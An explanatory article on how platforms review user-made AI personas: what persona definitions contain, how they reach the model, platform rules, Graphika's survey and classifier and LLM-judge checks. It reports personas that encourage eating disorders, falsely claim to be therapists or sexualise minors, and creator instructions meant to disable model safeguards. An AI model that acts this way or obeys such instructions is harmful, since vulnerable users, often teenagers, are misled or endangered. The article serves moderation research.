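# Moderating user-made AI personas: review, ratings and limits on definitions that shape many conversations

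## What a persona definition is and how it enters a conversation

User-made AI personas are chatbot identities that one person configures and other people talk to. The creator supplies a name, a personality and often an opening scene, and a company's language model generates the replies. Character.AI, which two former Google engineers founded in 2021, calls these personas characters. Other services call them bots, and OpenAI calls its version in ChatGPT a custom GPT. Their uses include fan fiction, romance, trip planning and amateur therapy. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2025) cites press figures that Character.AI had over 20 million monthly users in October 2024.

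A persona definition is the stored text, images, files and settings that the platform reuses in every conversation with a persona. Reviewing definitions is an obvious way for a platform to keep its personas within its rules, because one decision to approve, restrict or remove a definition takes effect in every chat at once, and the most popular personas have hundreds of millions of chats. But any harm mostly appears in the replies, and none exist yet when the creator publishes the persona. Lee and Joseph's list of the ten busiest personas includes one named Psychologist, with 197 million chats, whose greeting is "Hello, I'm a Psychologist. What brings you here today?" A reviewer can't predict from that greeting how the persona will answer a user who mentions suicide.

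### The parts of a definition

On Character.AI a creator fills in a form. Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, recorded its fields and their limits, which count letters, spaces and punctuation. The main ones are these:

| Field | Limit | What goes in it |
|---|---|---|
| Name (required) | 20 | The persona's name in chats and listings |
| Greeting (required) | 4,096 | The opening message of a new chat |
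| Tagline | 50 | A subtitle for listings |
| Description | 500 | A short self-portrait |
| Definition | 32,000 | Back story, manner of speaking, instructions on behaviour |
| Image | – | A picture of the persona |
| Tags | 5 tags | Categories for search |
| Visibility | – | Public (the default), unlisted or private |

The form's largest box is also called the definition, but in the wider sense a persona definition includes every row. The five text boxes hold up to 36,666 characters, which is roughly 6,000 words, or half an hour's reading for a reviewer. Few creators come near that limit. Lee and Joseph found a description in only 33% of the personas they collected, and text in the definition box in only 4%. The 4% is probably an underestimate, because a creator can keep that box private, and a crawler reading public pages may not be able to tell a hidden box from an empty one. Even so, the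 greeting is most of what there is to review for a great many personas.

Even the greeting can vary between chats, because a tick-box on the form lets the platform open each one with an AI-written variation on the creator's text. In July 2025, Character.AI also began to allow several greetings per persona. Kieserman and colleagues noticed that many creators put several figures into one persona, such as a family or a whole classroom. For these personas, a review question such as "how old is this character?" has no single answer.

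Users usually see less of a persona's definition than a reviewer could. In *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, Wei, Zhang and Tyson looked at 16 services and described a typical profile page as a short description, some tags and a popularity count. Most platforms do not show the full text that defines the persona.

Text in a persona's fields can change a reply only if it reaches the language model. To test which fields do so on Character.AI, Kieserman and colleagues made 40 copies of one persona and wrote the age 21 into a single field of each. They used the tagline, description, greeting and definition for ten copies each. When asked their age, 39 copies answered correctly and one refused to answer, so all four fields evidently reach the model. On Storychat, a smaller service, public biographies have no effect on the AI, but the description and first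 message do, according to its user guide. An offensive biography on Storychat is therefore a problem only on the profile page, while an offensive tagline on Character.AI can also affect the conversation.

A custom GPT is built differently. OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs* lists a public name, description and sample prompts. The instructions behind these apply to every conversation, and creators can upload up to 20 files of up to 512 megabytes each as "knowledge". Creators can also switch on web search, image generation or code execution. They can connect the GPT to outside services through apps that users have linked to their own accounts, or through "actions", which are connections the creator defines. A reviewer can read the instructions in minutes, but up to ten gigabytes of files could take far longer, and an outside service may return something different after the review.

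OpenAI is now replacing custom GPTs with plugins. Users with personal accounts can no longer create custom GPTs. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date, but OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* adds that arrangements may differ by plan. Plugins bundle reusable instructions with connected apps, according to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, and creators may be able to carry over a GPT's published instructions and files. Reviewers therefore have much the same material to check, though a plugin made in a company workspace starts out private.

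### How a reply comes about

The base model is the language model that produces the replies, apart from any persona. It retains nothing from one reply to the next. Each time the user sends a message, the platform's software assembles one long text, and the model continues it.

The platform's own instructions usually come first. The system prompt is the set of instructions that comes before the user's messages and sets the model's behaviour. The documentation of SillyTavern, an open-source chat program, describes it as usually the first thing the model receives. Character.AI has published Prompt Poet, a tool for assembling prompts. The sample template in its documentation, which the software-security firm Socket reproduces, opens with the persona's name and an instruction to be helpful and never harmful to humans.

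The persona definition also goes near the start of the input. In SillyTavern's *Context Template*, the default order is persona text, then example messages, then the chat so far, though users can move the persona text further down. Any stored memories come next. Blockchain News reports that Character.AI lets users pin messages to keep them in memory, and that its Facts feature automatically collects details about characters. The earlier messages and the new one come last. The Prompt Poet template ends with the persona's name and a colon so that the model continues in the persona's voice.

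An invented example illustrates the division of labour. A user has been chatting for a while about seabirds with Old Tam, a persona who is a lighthouse keeper in 1962.

| Piece of the input | Content in this case | Who wrote it | Can a reviewer see it before publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform instructions | Stay in character, be helpful, do no harm | The platform | Yes |
| Persona definition | Tam speaks in short sentences and knows the local waters by heart; a greeting about the kettle and the wind | The creator | Yes |
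| Stored memory | The visitor owns a small rowing boat | The user, or software that extracts facts | No |
| Earlier messages | Twenty messages about puffins | The user and the base model | No |
| New message | A question about whether to row out tonight | The user | No |

Suppose a persona replies that the sea looks calm enough. That is a good line for a user who is writing a story, but a user with a real boat has received an invented forecast from a model that was given no weather report. The persona's definition is the same in both cases, and there is nothing wrong with it.

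When a chat grows longer than the model can take, the software has to cut some of the text. Prompt Poet drops the oldest messages first. Chaiverse's *Prompt Guiding Explained*, a guide for developers who supply models to the companion app Chai, says that Chai always keeps the persona text but cuts the example dialogue. This is a reason to review definitions, because the creator's text can still be in the prompt at message five hundred, long after the user's own first messages have been cut.

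Reviews are also less reliable because the model's input and the model itself can vary. SillyTavern sends the model only the parts included in its template, so the same definition can produce different inputs under different settings. On some of the platforms that Wei and colleagues examined, users choose the model and adjust how random its output is. ChatGPT users can often switch models too, and when OpenAI withdraws a model, it automatically moves the affected GPTs to a similar one. An approved persona may therefore run on a model released after the review.

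OpenAI states that custom GPTs, by contrast, use neither saved memory nor previous conversations. On the web, however, a user can bring a GPT into an ongoing ChatGPT conversation, and everything already in that conversation carries over. Creators cannot read the chats people have with their GPTs, so a well-meaning creator may never learn that the instructions don't work as intended.

Conflicts between parts of the input add further uncertainty. Developers train their models to rank instructions by who issued them, but that ranking does not settle contradictions within one creator's text. In a second round of tests, Kieserman and colleagues built 50 personas with different ages in different fields. Some fields seemed to prevail over others, but not consistently. Personas with more ages were more likely to give an age that appeared in none of their fields. The tests used only ninety copies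 of one character, and age is a simple fact, but the results are enough to cast doubt on any review that relies on a single field saying "this character is an adult".

### How many personas there are, and which ones people use

Nobody outside the companies has a firm count of personas. For Character.AI, Kieserman and colleagues cite 18 million, while *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, a paper by Blake, Carter and Velloso from the same April 2026 conference, cites more than 10 million. An undated Chaiverse guide gives about 5 million for Chai. Wei and colleagues (February 2026) mention hundreds of thousands on a single platform. The services they studied range from Character.AI and JanitorAI, each with over 100 million visits a month, to Botify AI, with about half a million. OpenAI's help pages on custom GPTs give no total.

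Outsiders learn what a catalogue contains largely by crawling it. Lee and Joseph ran their crawler on Character.AI from 11 July 2024 to 15 January 2025. It started with the creators whose personas appeared on the homepage, then moved to the accounts those creators followed, and then to the accounts those accounts followed. It took up to five random personas from each account. The crawl found 3,023,955 personas and 1,266,245 users. For the content analysis, Lee and Joseph kept 2,135,118 greetings that were in English and longer than 50 letters.

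About 48,000 personas, 1.6% of the sample, accounted for more than 80% of all chats, while the median persona had 373 chats. The most used persona, a video-game villain named Scaramouche, had 457 million, and the top ten together had about 2.6 billion. Activity was also uneven among creators. The median user had made two personas, while the ten most followed creators had each made between 100 and 700, which had drawn between 216 million and almost a billion chats per creator.

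The way the crawl worked bears on these numbers. Starting from the homepage and following the follows favours well-connected creators. Taking at most five personas per account works the other way, because it misses nearly everything by somebody who has made 700. A bug also cost the crawl almost 194,000 personas with long greetings. So the 80% figure belongs to the sample, and the share for the whole site could lie on either side of it. The general picture is safe enough, however, because a second crawl with another method found it again. Between April and August 2025 Kieserman and colleagues gathered 5,761,412 personas by 337,863 creators, beginning from the site's own index of pages, which Character.AI has since discontinued. The median in a random sample of 1,000 was 796 interactions. Among the 1,468 most popular it was 28.8 million, roughly 36,000 times as many. (They take the public counter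 to mean messages exchanged, where Lee and Joseph take it to mean chats, so the medians of the two crawls should not be set side by side.)

Fan fiction dominates what people make. By a cautious count, a quarter of the English greetings drew on an identifiable fictional world or celebrity fandom, and by a generous count more than half did. Anime and other animated series were the most common sources, ahead of video games. Personas of real people make up a smaller share, but those of celebrities, athletes and K-pop singers had 2.2 billion chats.

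Lee and Joseph found recurring plots across these worlds. School crushes were the most popular romance, and there were many jealous or cheating boyfriends and arranged marriages to mafia bosses. Some greetings let users rehearse coming out as transgender. Others cast the user as someone caught self-harming and then comforted, or offered an open-ended session with a therapist. When two annotators compared the user's role with the other characters in a greeting, they judged the user less powerful in 43% of cases and more powerful in 17%. A few personas were just notices in which creators took requests or advertised their social media accounts.

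Most of this is neither clearly harmless nor clearly forbidden, and a short greeting seldom determines how a chat will go. The users' ages make this more awkward. Blake and colleagues studied 4,172 members of Character.AI's official Discord server and found that half were between 13 and 17 and that 59% made their own characters. The server's chat forum attracts the site's keenest users, so these figures may not hold for all users. Both crawls predate November 2025, when Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats, so today's catalogue may look different.

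The concentration could make human review more manageable, since people could conceivably read 48,000 definitions but never 18 million. However, nobody knows on the day of publication which personas will end up among the 48,000, and even a persona of median popularity has had several hundred chats.

### Measuring whether a check works

With catalogues of this size, classifiers do much of the checking. A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes, such as "breaks the rule" and "does not". Suppose one checks 1,000 definitions, of which 50 break a rule. It flags 60, and 40 of those flags are right. The other 20 are false positives, which are acceptable definitions that it flagged anyway.

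Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 40 out of 60, or 67%. Recall is the share of real violations that the classifier catches, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, the F1 score is 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is low if either precision or recall is low. A classifier that flagged all 1,000 definitions would have perfect recall, but its precision would be 5% and its F1 score about 0.1.

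Wei and colleagues trained a model to pick out less safe personas and report an F1 score of 0.81. That score could come from precision and recall of 81% each, or from precision of 70% and recall of 96%. In the second case, a platform using the model would wrongly flag many more creators but miss far fewer bad personas.

Precision falls when violations are rarer. If only 5 of the 1,000 definitions broke the rule and the classifier were just as good at telling them apart, it would catch 4 and produce about 21 false positives, so precision would fall from 67% to 16%. Precision measured on a test set with many violations will therefore be higher than on a real catalogue, where most personas are harmless. The number of errors also grows with the size of the catalogue. At the rates in the first example, a catalogue of 18 million would produce 360,000 false positives and 180,000 missed violations.

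All these scores also depend on people first deciding the right answers, which is easy for some questions. When Lee and Joseph checked their filter for English greetings against human readers, its precision was 100% and its recall 99.2%, and the readers had disagreed on only one greeting in 250. Their annotators agreed less about which stock plot a greeting followed, scoring only 0.68 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Deciding whether a persona "romanticises abuse" is surely more like identifying a plot than identifying English.

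## Which personas platforms forbid

Companies define violations quite differently. Character.AI and JanitorAI write their rules for role-play, OpenAI for a general assistant, and Meta for a social network. Meta announced in *Create Your Own Custom AI With AI Studio* (2024) that its AI Studio lets anyone make and share AI characters on the web or in the Instagram app.

Most of the rules concern a persona's identity, purpose or status. Identity rules cover who the persona is, such as a real person, someone who has died, a child or a character owned by a film studio. Purpose rules cover what it is for, such as romance, cheating or extremism. Status rules cover what it claims to be, above all a doctor or a therapist. Reviewers can often judge identity from a name and a picture, but in many cases they need to see the persona's replies to judge its purpose or status.

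### The current texts

ConductAtlas, an independent service that archives companies' terms, copied Character.AI's community guidelines on 11 May 2026 and found the same text on 21 October. JanitorAI last edited its *Harassment* page, which contains the rule on real people, on 5 November 2026, and its *Content Guidelines Glossary* on 18 June. JanitorAI introduces its other policies on an index page, *Characters & Personas*. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November, and its *Plugin guidelines* cover the plugins that are replacing custom GPTs.

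| Subject | Character.AI | JanitorAI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | No impersonation; no use of a name or likeness without permission or outside "permissible contexts" | Celebrities are fine; no private individuals, influencers or streamers | No impersonation; no likeness without consent where it could mislead people |
| Minors | No child exploitation or grooming | No underage personas at all | No sexualising of under-18s; no "underaged sexual or violent roleplay" |
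| Copyrighted characters | Removal after a report | Removal at the rights holder's request | Plugins may use only material that their makers own or have permission to use |
| Romance and sex | No pornography or nudity | Adults-only service; no sex or romance between blood relatives | No rule against romance; plugins must suit users aged 13 to 17 |
| Extremism | No promotion or depiction of terrorism or extremist ideologies | No celebrating, re-enacting or romanticising of real tragedies | No terrorism or hate-based violence |
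| Professional claims | No seeking or giving of medical, legal, financial or tax advice | Not among its twelve policy areas | No suggestion that the AI holds professional credentials |

Meta's spokespeople have given two accounts of its rule on personas of real people that are hard to reconcile. In 2024 a Business Insider reporter found a persona of the YouTuber MrBeast that claimed to be "the real deal". Meta removed it, and a spokesperson said its policies prohibit AIs that impersonate any individual without explicit permission. A year later Reuters found flirtatious personas of Taylor Swift and other celebrities. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone then said that users could make celebrity characters if they labelled them as parodies, and that some users had not done so, according to HotHardware's *Meta Allegedly Made Flirty AI Chatbots Of Taylor Swift & Other Celebs*. Either Meta had relaxed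 the rule, or it had never counted a labelled parody as impersonation. A reviewer would need to know whether to require proof of permission or only a label.

### What became of OpenAI's romance ban

OpenAI no longer has a rule against romantic personas. It introduced one on 10 January 2024, when it wrote separate rules for the GPT Store, its public catalogue of custom GPTs. The company banned GPTs aimed at "fostering romantic companionship or performing regulated activities" (Bai, 2024, *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*). Users broke the ban within two days. The Decoder's *OpenAI struggles to keep virtual romance in check* lists "Korean Girlfriend" and "Virtual Sweetheart" among the GPTs that broke it.

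A rule may go unenforced even when a reviewer could apply it by reading one line. Virtual Sweetheart's purpose, for example, was clear from its name. OpenAI had automated checks, human reviewers and user reports, yet GPTs with such names stayed up long enough for journalists to collect them. *Towards Safer Chatbots* (2025) later described GPTs that broke the store's rules as apparently widespread.

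OpenAI probably dropped the ban on 29 October 2025, when it replaced its service-specific rules with one set for all its products. The current rules have no section on GPTs and don't mention romantic companionship. The store is still open, but OpenAI is retiring the GPTs in it. The standard retirement date for Enterprise workspaces is 11 December 2026, but those under the US government's FedRAMP security programme or with an approved deferral have until 11 February 2027. Dates for other plans may differ.

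OpenAI's plugin guidelines also omit romance, but the company has put off "mature (18+) experiences" until it has suitable age checks, so it would reject an erotic companion. It might accept a non-sexual romantic companion, but it also wants plugins to do something ChatGPT can't already do, which may be hard to show for a persona that only talks.

### Who the persona is

In October 2024 the Telegraph, a British newspaper, found personas on Character.AI that users had modelled on two dead girls. Molly Russell was 14 when she took her own life in 2017, after viewing material about suicide and self-harm online. Brianna Ghey was 16 when two other teenagers murdered her in 2023. Character.AI deleted the personas.

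A persona of Molly Russell would be unacceptable even if it were kind in every reply, never mentioned how she died, and gave sensible advice about homework, because a stranger would be using a dead child's name and face and putting words in her mouth. The reviewer can therefore decide from the name, the picture and perhaps a line of biography, without testing the replies.

Of today's rules, Character.AI's covers such a case most clearly, since it applies to private individuals as well as public figures and requires permission, which neither girl could give. However, the wording in ConductAtlas' *Impersonation Prohibition* leaves a gap, because Character.AI does not define the "permissible contexts" in which permission might be unnecessary. JanitorAI's ban on recreating "real private individuals" should cover both personas, though JanitorAI does not specify whether a person remains a private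 individual after death. OpenAI's rule on likeness depends on deception, so a creator could reasonably argue from the wording alone that it allows a persona labelled "AI tribute to Molly Russell", because the label deceives nobody.

None of these texts settles who may give permission for a persona of someone who has died. Parents who wanted a persona of their dead child would presumably be in a different position from a stranger, but their definitions would look the same.

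Matching names is not enough to enforce a rule like this. Many living people are called Molly Russell, and a creator can misspell a name but use a photograph that identifies the person. JanitorAI has tried to address the second problem by treating anything recognisably associated with a person as a depiction of that person. This includes a streamer's animated avatar, a Minecraft skin, or a character the person plays on a role-play server. Changing the name slightly or adding a disclaimer does not exempt a persona from the rule.

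Under the rules on the same page, reviewers must judge fame. JanitorAI permits personas of public figures with "widely recognized celebrity status" but excludes content creators, influencers, streamers and sex workers from that group. It therefore allows a persona of Taylor Swift but not one of MrBeast, who is better known than most film actors. This is an odd way to define celebrity, but reviewers can at least apply it from a profile page.

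Platforms differ on whether a persona may be a minor at all. JanitorAI prohibits the creation or role-play of an underage persona "under all circumstances", so a reviewer only has to establish the persona's age. Character.AI and OpenAI prohibit the sexual exploitation of minors. Under their rules, a 15-year-old in a school comedy can be a legitimate character, and a violation may appear only when a user makes the conversation sexual. JanitorAI's rule excludes some harmless stories, but its moderators can apply it before anybody chats.

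Even then the age may be unclear. Kieserman and colleagues' tests with contradictory ages on Character.AI showed that a single field is weak evidence of age. JanitorAI's moderators may remove a persona "with vague or contradictory age coding" as minor content without establishing that the character is a child. This will sometimes be unfair to a careless creator, and JanitorAI tells creators that its decisions are final.

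Copyrighted characters are hard to rule on because a reviewer can tell from the definition that a persona is Hermione Granger, but not whether the studio objects to it. OpenAI's plugin rule lets developers use only intellectual property that they own or have permission to use. If Character.AI adopted that rule, it would have to remove much of its fan fiction. Instead, it waits for complaints. Futurism's *Waking Up the Moderators* reports that Character.AI deleted a large group of personas based on Warner Bros. Discovery properties, including popular ones from "Harry Potter" and "Game of Thrones", which infuriated their users.

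### What the persona is for

A persona's purpose is easy to judge when its creator advertises it, as with the girlfriends in the GPT Store. Late in 2024, Maggie Harrison Dupré of the news site Futurism flagged a Character.AI persona called "Your Uncle", whose public description called it "creepy and perverted" and said that it forced itself on the user. The persona was still live and had over 80,000 conversations when Harrison Dupré wrote *Character.AI Promises Changes After Revelations of Pedophile and Suicide Bots*. The company's terms already forbade depictions of child sexual abuse.

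OpenAI's old romance ban applied to GPTs "dedicated" to romance, and a reviewer can't always tell from a GPT's instructions whether it fits that description. For example, an invented GPT called Ji-woo is a patient tutor who teaches Korean through everyday conversation, and its instructions don't mention romance. If most users flirt with Ji-woo and the base model flirts back, the GPT has become a companion in practice, but reviewers could discover this only from the conversations. Whether Ji-woo is then "dedicated" to romance depends on whether the word refers to what the creator intended or to what people mostly do with the GPT, and the two readings may give different answers.

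Rules against cheating are even harder to apply. OpenAI prohibits using its services for academic dishonesty, and a reviewer could easily reject a persona named "Essay Writer That Beats Your Professor". But a persona that drafts essays on request might serve both a student who hands in the draft and one who studies it, and its replies would be the same. A reviewer can't settle such a case by reading the definition or testing the persona's behaviour, because the dishonesty takes place outside the chat.

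For extremism and self-harm, the platforms mostly forbid promotion. Character.AI's guidelines, as ConductAtlas quotes them, prohibit the "promotion, glorification, or encouragement" of self-harm, suicide and eating disorders, and ask users to be mindful when they discuss those subjects. The definition of a persona who has recovered from anorexia and talks about it could be entirely decent, but the persona could still encourage an eating disorder in its reply to a user who mentions having skipped meals for two days.

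Creators may still have to answer for those replies. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, the builder of a GPT is solely responsible, as between the builder and OpenAI, for its instructions and any output based on them. Builders cannot read those conversations, so they could breach the terms without any way of finding out. Cantina is a smaller social app where people bring bots into group chats. Its *Community Guidelines and Policies* instead make whoever adds a bot to a room responsible for what it generates there.

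Sometimes the platform's own rules are at fault, rather than the creator or the user. In 2025 Reuters obtained internal Meta guidelines that allowed a bot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation. Meta told Reuters that the passages were errors and had been removed, according to PC Gamer's *Meta's AI rules permitted sensual chats with kids*. Even a correct review of every persona definition could have left this problem in place.

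### What the persona claims to be

OpenAI has the most direct rule on professional claims. Its users may not "state or imply that the AI itself holds professional credentials", or offer tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Reviewers can check the first requirement largely by reading the persona's instructions and opening line, where a statement such as "I am a licensed therapist" would break the rule.

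Character.AI instead bars users from seeking or providing medical, legal, financial or tax advice on the service, according to ConductAtlas. The greeting of the popular Psychologist persona would be a problem by itself under OpenAI's wording, but a reviewer applying Character.AI's rule would have to find out whether the persona goes on to give medical advice, and decide whether comfort after a bad day counts.

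Harrison Dupré also found Character.AI profiles that claimed "expertise" in "crisis intervention", some of which went straight into scenarios about suicidal thoughts. Two families who sued the company in December 2024 objected to personas presented as trained psychotherapists. 404 Media's *Instagram is blocking minors from accessing chatbot platform AI Studio* quotes the families, who alleged that such misrepresentations and the targeting of children made the characters "particularly dangerous". Whatever the outcome of the case, a user in distress has more reason to follow bad advice from a persona presented as a therapist than from an obviously fictional one.

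Reviewers will still miss some claims if they only read the definition, so they also have to question the persona. A definition may describe only "Dr Hale, warm, unhurried, forty years in the same village practice", which is fine for a character in a story. The problem arises if a user steps outside the story to ask whether Dr Hale is really qualified and the base model, still in character, answers yes. OpenAI's phrase "the AI itself" may leave room for a fictional doctor, provided that the persona drops the pretence when someone sincerely asks.

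### What Graphika found

The most detailed survey of forbidden personas across several platforms is *Character Flaws*, published in 2025 by Graphika, a company that maps online networks. Graphika chose five of the busiest sites by public traffic figures: Character.AI, SpicyChat, Chub AI, CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI. It searched them for personas active on 31 January 2025, using terms chosen for each site and each of three categories.

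To learn how the creators worked, the researchers also collected the 20,000 most popular posts from August 2024 to January 2025 in each of eight Reddit forums. They also used material from the message board 4chan and public groups on the chat service Discord, along with an existing map of X accounts concerned with eating disorders and self-harm.

| Category | What Graphika counted |
|---|---|
| Sexualised minors | 7,140 personas labelled as sexualised girls on Chub AI, plus around 4,000 labelled as underage in abuse scenarios; over 100 examples on the other four sites |
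| Eating disorders and self-harm | No total; single personas with roughly 3,000 to 15,000 chats |
| Hate and violent extremism | No more than 50 on any site |

Graphika counted more than 10,000 personas labelled as sexualised minors, nearly all of them on Chub AI. That site is mainly a library of "character cards", which are persona definitions saved as files that people can download and run in other programs. The figure is therefore strong evidence about Chub AI but very little evidence about Character.AI. The analysts counted labels and did not talk to any of the personas, so the study's largest finding came from reviewing definitions. This was fairly easy because the creators had labelled the personas for anyone searching.

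The counts cannot be used as rates, because searching for known terms misses personas whose creators do not use them, and Graphika does not report how many personas each site held in total. It does give a rough scale for extremist personas, at most 50 among tens or hundreds of thousands. The extremist ones included six of Adolf Hitler across the five sites, almost a dozen of Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing a health-insurance executive, and at least three demeaning versions of George Floyd, whom a Minneapolis police officer murdered in 2020.

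The analysts did hold conversations with eating disorder personas. They distinguished "buddies", which claim to be starving themselves too and cheer the user on, from "coaches", which bully the user into eating less. One buddy responded with delight when an analyst claimed to be two days into a fast. Several coaches opened with an insult about the user's body or lack of willpower. A reviewer could reject such a coach on its greeting alone, but a buddy might look like a friendly peer until a user mentioned food.

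Graphika found that many creators knew the rules and worked around them. Some disguised a forbidden name and relied on the picture to identify the character. Others blurred a character's age, or gave one age in the text and suggested another in the image. Many used slang particular to their own communities. Some definitions also included instructions meant to disable the model's safeguards. Reviewers therefore have to know the slang and read the fields together, and a list of banned words will soon be out of date.

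Reddit users who made adult personas broadly agreed that under-18s should stay off adult platforms. Some of them also thought sexualised characters who appear to be minors went too far, while contributors to one 4chan board showed little concern.

### Villains in fiction

Scaramouche, the busiest persona in Lee and Joseph's sample, is a villain, and any rule against cruel personas would remove much of what people come for. It would also be a bad rule for fiction generally. Readers can enjoy a villain without admiring one, and stories need people who lie, threaten and kill. Someone writing *Othello*, for example, could not use an Iago whom the platform had made considerate.

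Character.AI and JanitorAI both accept dark themes in fiction in principle. Character.AI's policy, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content*, encourages "bold storytelling" but prohibits "any promotion or depiction of real-world violence, torture, gore". Taken literally, "depiction" would rule out a persona of a soldier describing the Somme. Character.AI presumably doesn't mean that, but the text doesn't specify which depictions moderators should allow. JanitorAI is more specific. It allows torture in a clearly fictional setting if the persona doesn't glamorise or fetishise it, allows suicidal thoughts in a serious narrative, and requires labels on discriminatory themes.

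A platform can allow villain personas and still ban advice that would help with real crimes. The usual worry is that villains make a model more willing to give such advice, but a character can be cruel without giving it. A court poisoner can gloat over a dead duke, threaten the user's character and describe the body in detail without naming a working dose. The scene doesn't need the dose, and novelists have long left it out. Character.AI seems to take roughly this approach with its separate ban on real-world instructions for illegal activities.

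This answer works for harmful information, but not for Graphika's eating-disorder coaches, who give hardly any information that a user couldn't find in a diet book. Their cruelty is itself the harm, because they sneer at the user's actual body, whereas Scaramouche sneers at a character the user is playing. A definition often shows this difference, since a greeting that sets a scene and gives the user a part establishes a fiction, while a greeting about the user's own weight does not.

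It also does not cover villains who were real people. Graphika found personas of the Columbine, Parkland and Sandy Hook killers, and judged that most of the mass-shooter personas it found were there for erotic role-play, with the murders as backstory. Such a persona can offend the victims' families even if it gives no criminal advice. JanitorAI now forbids personas that "reenact, romanticize, parody, or trivialize" real tragedies, but allows critical treatment of the same themes. That rule clearly forbids a flirtatious school shooter, but a concentration-camp guard in a serious historical drama is harder to judge. The guard persona re-enacts a real atrocity but may do so critically, and the creator's few lines of text might not show whether it does.

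A reviewer can tell from the invented poisoner's definition that the setting is a fictional court and that the creator has not asked for real recipes, but can't tell how the persona will respond if a user, forty messages in, has the apprentice ask the master for exact quantities. That depends on the base model and any filters the platform runs, so the same definition could produce different answers on two platforms.

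## Reading a definition before it is published

Reviewers who read a definition judge the persona without talking to it, so they can't settle cases like the poisoner's. For other cases, platforms can use word lists, trained classifiers, language models and human readers, in rising order of cost. Most of the evidence on how well these methods work comes from outside researchers who ran similar checks on published catalogues, so they were often looking at personas that a platform's own review had missed.

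### Word lists

A word-list filter compares what a creator types with a set of banned words and refuses the text if one matches. Kieserman and colleagues verified that Character.AI has a basic filter of this kind for slurs and profanity, but they found a persona openly described as a "pedophile". They reported it to the company, and it was still there several months later.

Kieserman and colleagues took this as a sign that Character.AI enforces its filter inconsistently. The word may instead be missing from the filter's list, since it is neither a slur nor a swear word and a detective persona could use it innocently. The months of inaction after someone reported the persona are harder to excuse.

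Longer lists cause the opposite problem by matching words that are often harmless. For *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores*, Hou, Zhao and Wang (2024) compiled a list of 31,783 entries in eight languages from platform policies, public datasets and additions by GPT-4o. They searched the instructions of 57,317 custom chatbots from several stores, including the GPT Store, FlowGPT and Character.AI, and counted every chatbot with at least two matches. Frequent matches included "violent" (7,581 chatbots), "fight" (5,039), "love" (3,680) and "power" (2,668).

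A knight who would fight for love therefore matches the list twice. An instruction never to write anything violent or explicit would also match twice, because both words are on the list and simple matching ignores the "never", so a careful creator could fail the check by forbidding the content it is meant to catch.

### Text and image classifiers

A text classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, then scores each new text for categories such as hate or sexual content. The platform picks a threshold and either blocks texts that score above it or passes them to a person. Unlike word lists, classifiers take some account of context, but they vary a good deal in how much unsafe text they catch. Wei and colleagues compared three classifiers on 500 question-and-answer pairs that they had labelled by hand. Qwen3Guard caught 95% of the unsafe answers and WildGuard caught 72%, with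 similar precision (82% and 79%). Persona definitions are probably harder to classify than these answers to dangerous questions, because most definitions only describe a character.

Standard categories also fit platform rules badly. For example, no ready-made classifier has a category for JanitorAI's distinction between celebrities and streamers. A platform could train its own classifier, but would have to retrain it whenever the rule changed.

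Image classifiers similarly score the persona's picture for nudity or gore, and other software can compare it with known illegal images. Platforms need these checks because some creators, as Graphika found, disguise a forbidden name and let the picture identify the character. But a platform that scores text and picture separately can approve a persona whose text gives an age of 19 and whose picture, harmless in itself, shows somebody much younger. Hou and colleagues and Wei and colleagues worked from text, so their results don't measure how well picture checks perform.

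### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a language model that decides whether a text breaks a rule. The platform gives it the written policy and the definition, and it returns a verdict or a score, usually with a reason. When the policy changes, the platform only has to supply the new wording.

Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) tried this in *GPTRACKER* on 755,297 custom GPTs collected between March and October 2024. They asked GPT-4o mini to score each GPT's name, description and suggested opening prompts against 11 forbidden uses, ranging from malware to political lobbying. They ran every query three times and flagged a GPT if its average score was at least 0.70. They chose a language model partly because software that measures similarity of meaning rates "detect AI-generated fake news" and "generate fake news" as almost the same, though only the second is a violation.

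On a sample of 459 GPTs labelled by two of the researchers, the judge had 74% precision and 83% recall. The recall figure is overstated because every GPT in the sample had already scored at least 0.5, so violations with lower scores weren't counted as misses. Raising the threshold to 0.90 would have increased precision to 81% but cut recall to 21%.

The judge flagged 3,166 GPTs in the whole collection, and two researchers then confirmed 2,051 of them, or 65%. The confirmed GPTs made up 0.27% of the collection. The true share was surely higher, because Shen and colleagues could read only the public text, not the instructions behind it.

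A chatbot's instructions can be very different from its public text. Hou and colleagues used a language model to compare the two for 42,892 chatbots and found a poor match in 35%. One chatbot on FlowGPT was described as "the most secure AI source", but its instructions contained code for spreading viruses. Most mismatches were more ordinary, such as missing or conflicting details. Still, a platform that reviews only the listing will miss the worst cases. It can review the instructions too, since it stores them.

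Hou and colleagues checked the 57,317 sets of instructions with an LLM judge as well as their word list. Both methods flagged the same 15,996 chatbots, and at least one method flagged 31,494. The methods therefore disagreed about nearly half of the flagged chatbots, although Hou and colleagues describe the results as largely consistent. They counted only the overlap and concluded that 28% of the chatbots had malicious instructions. The share was 54% on FlowGPT and 3% on the GPT Store. Even 3% is more than ten times what Shen and colleagues found there. Part of this difference must come from reading the instructions, and part from the looser standard, since Shen and colleagues counted only GPTs that two people had confirmed.

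Microsoft checks custom agents built on its Copilot assistant before publication, though its documentation doesn't specify what kind of software reads them. If an agent fails, its creator has to revise the name, description or instructions and try again. Microsoft's example of a failing agent is CityRanker, a travel assistant whose instructions include persuading users to hate low-ranked cities and suggesting that they join violent groups. The creator learns only that the agent "might encourage harmful actions".

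One of Microsoft's grounds for rejecting an agent is that it provokes arguments, which covers agents that are hostile, stubborn in a belief or intent on misleading people. This is reasonable for an office assistant, but a role-play site needs villains, so an LLM judge that applied such a policy perfectly there would still make the wrong decisions.

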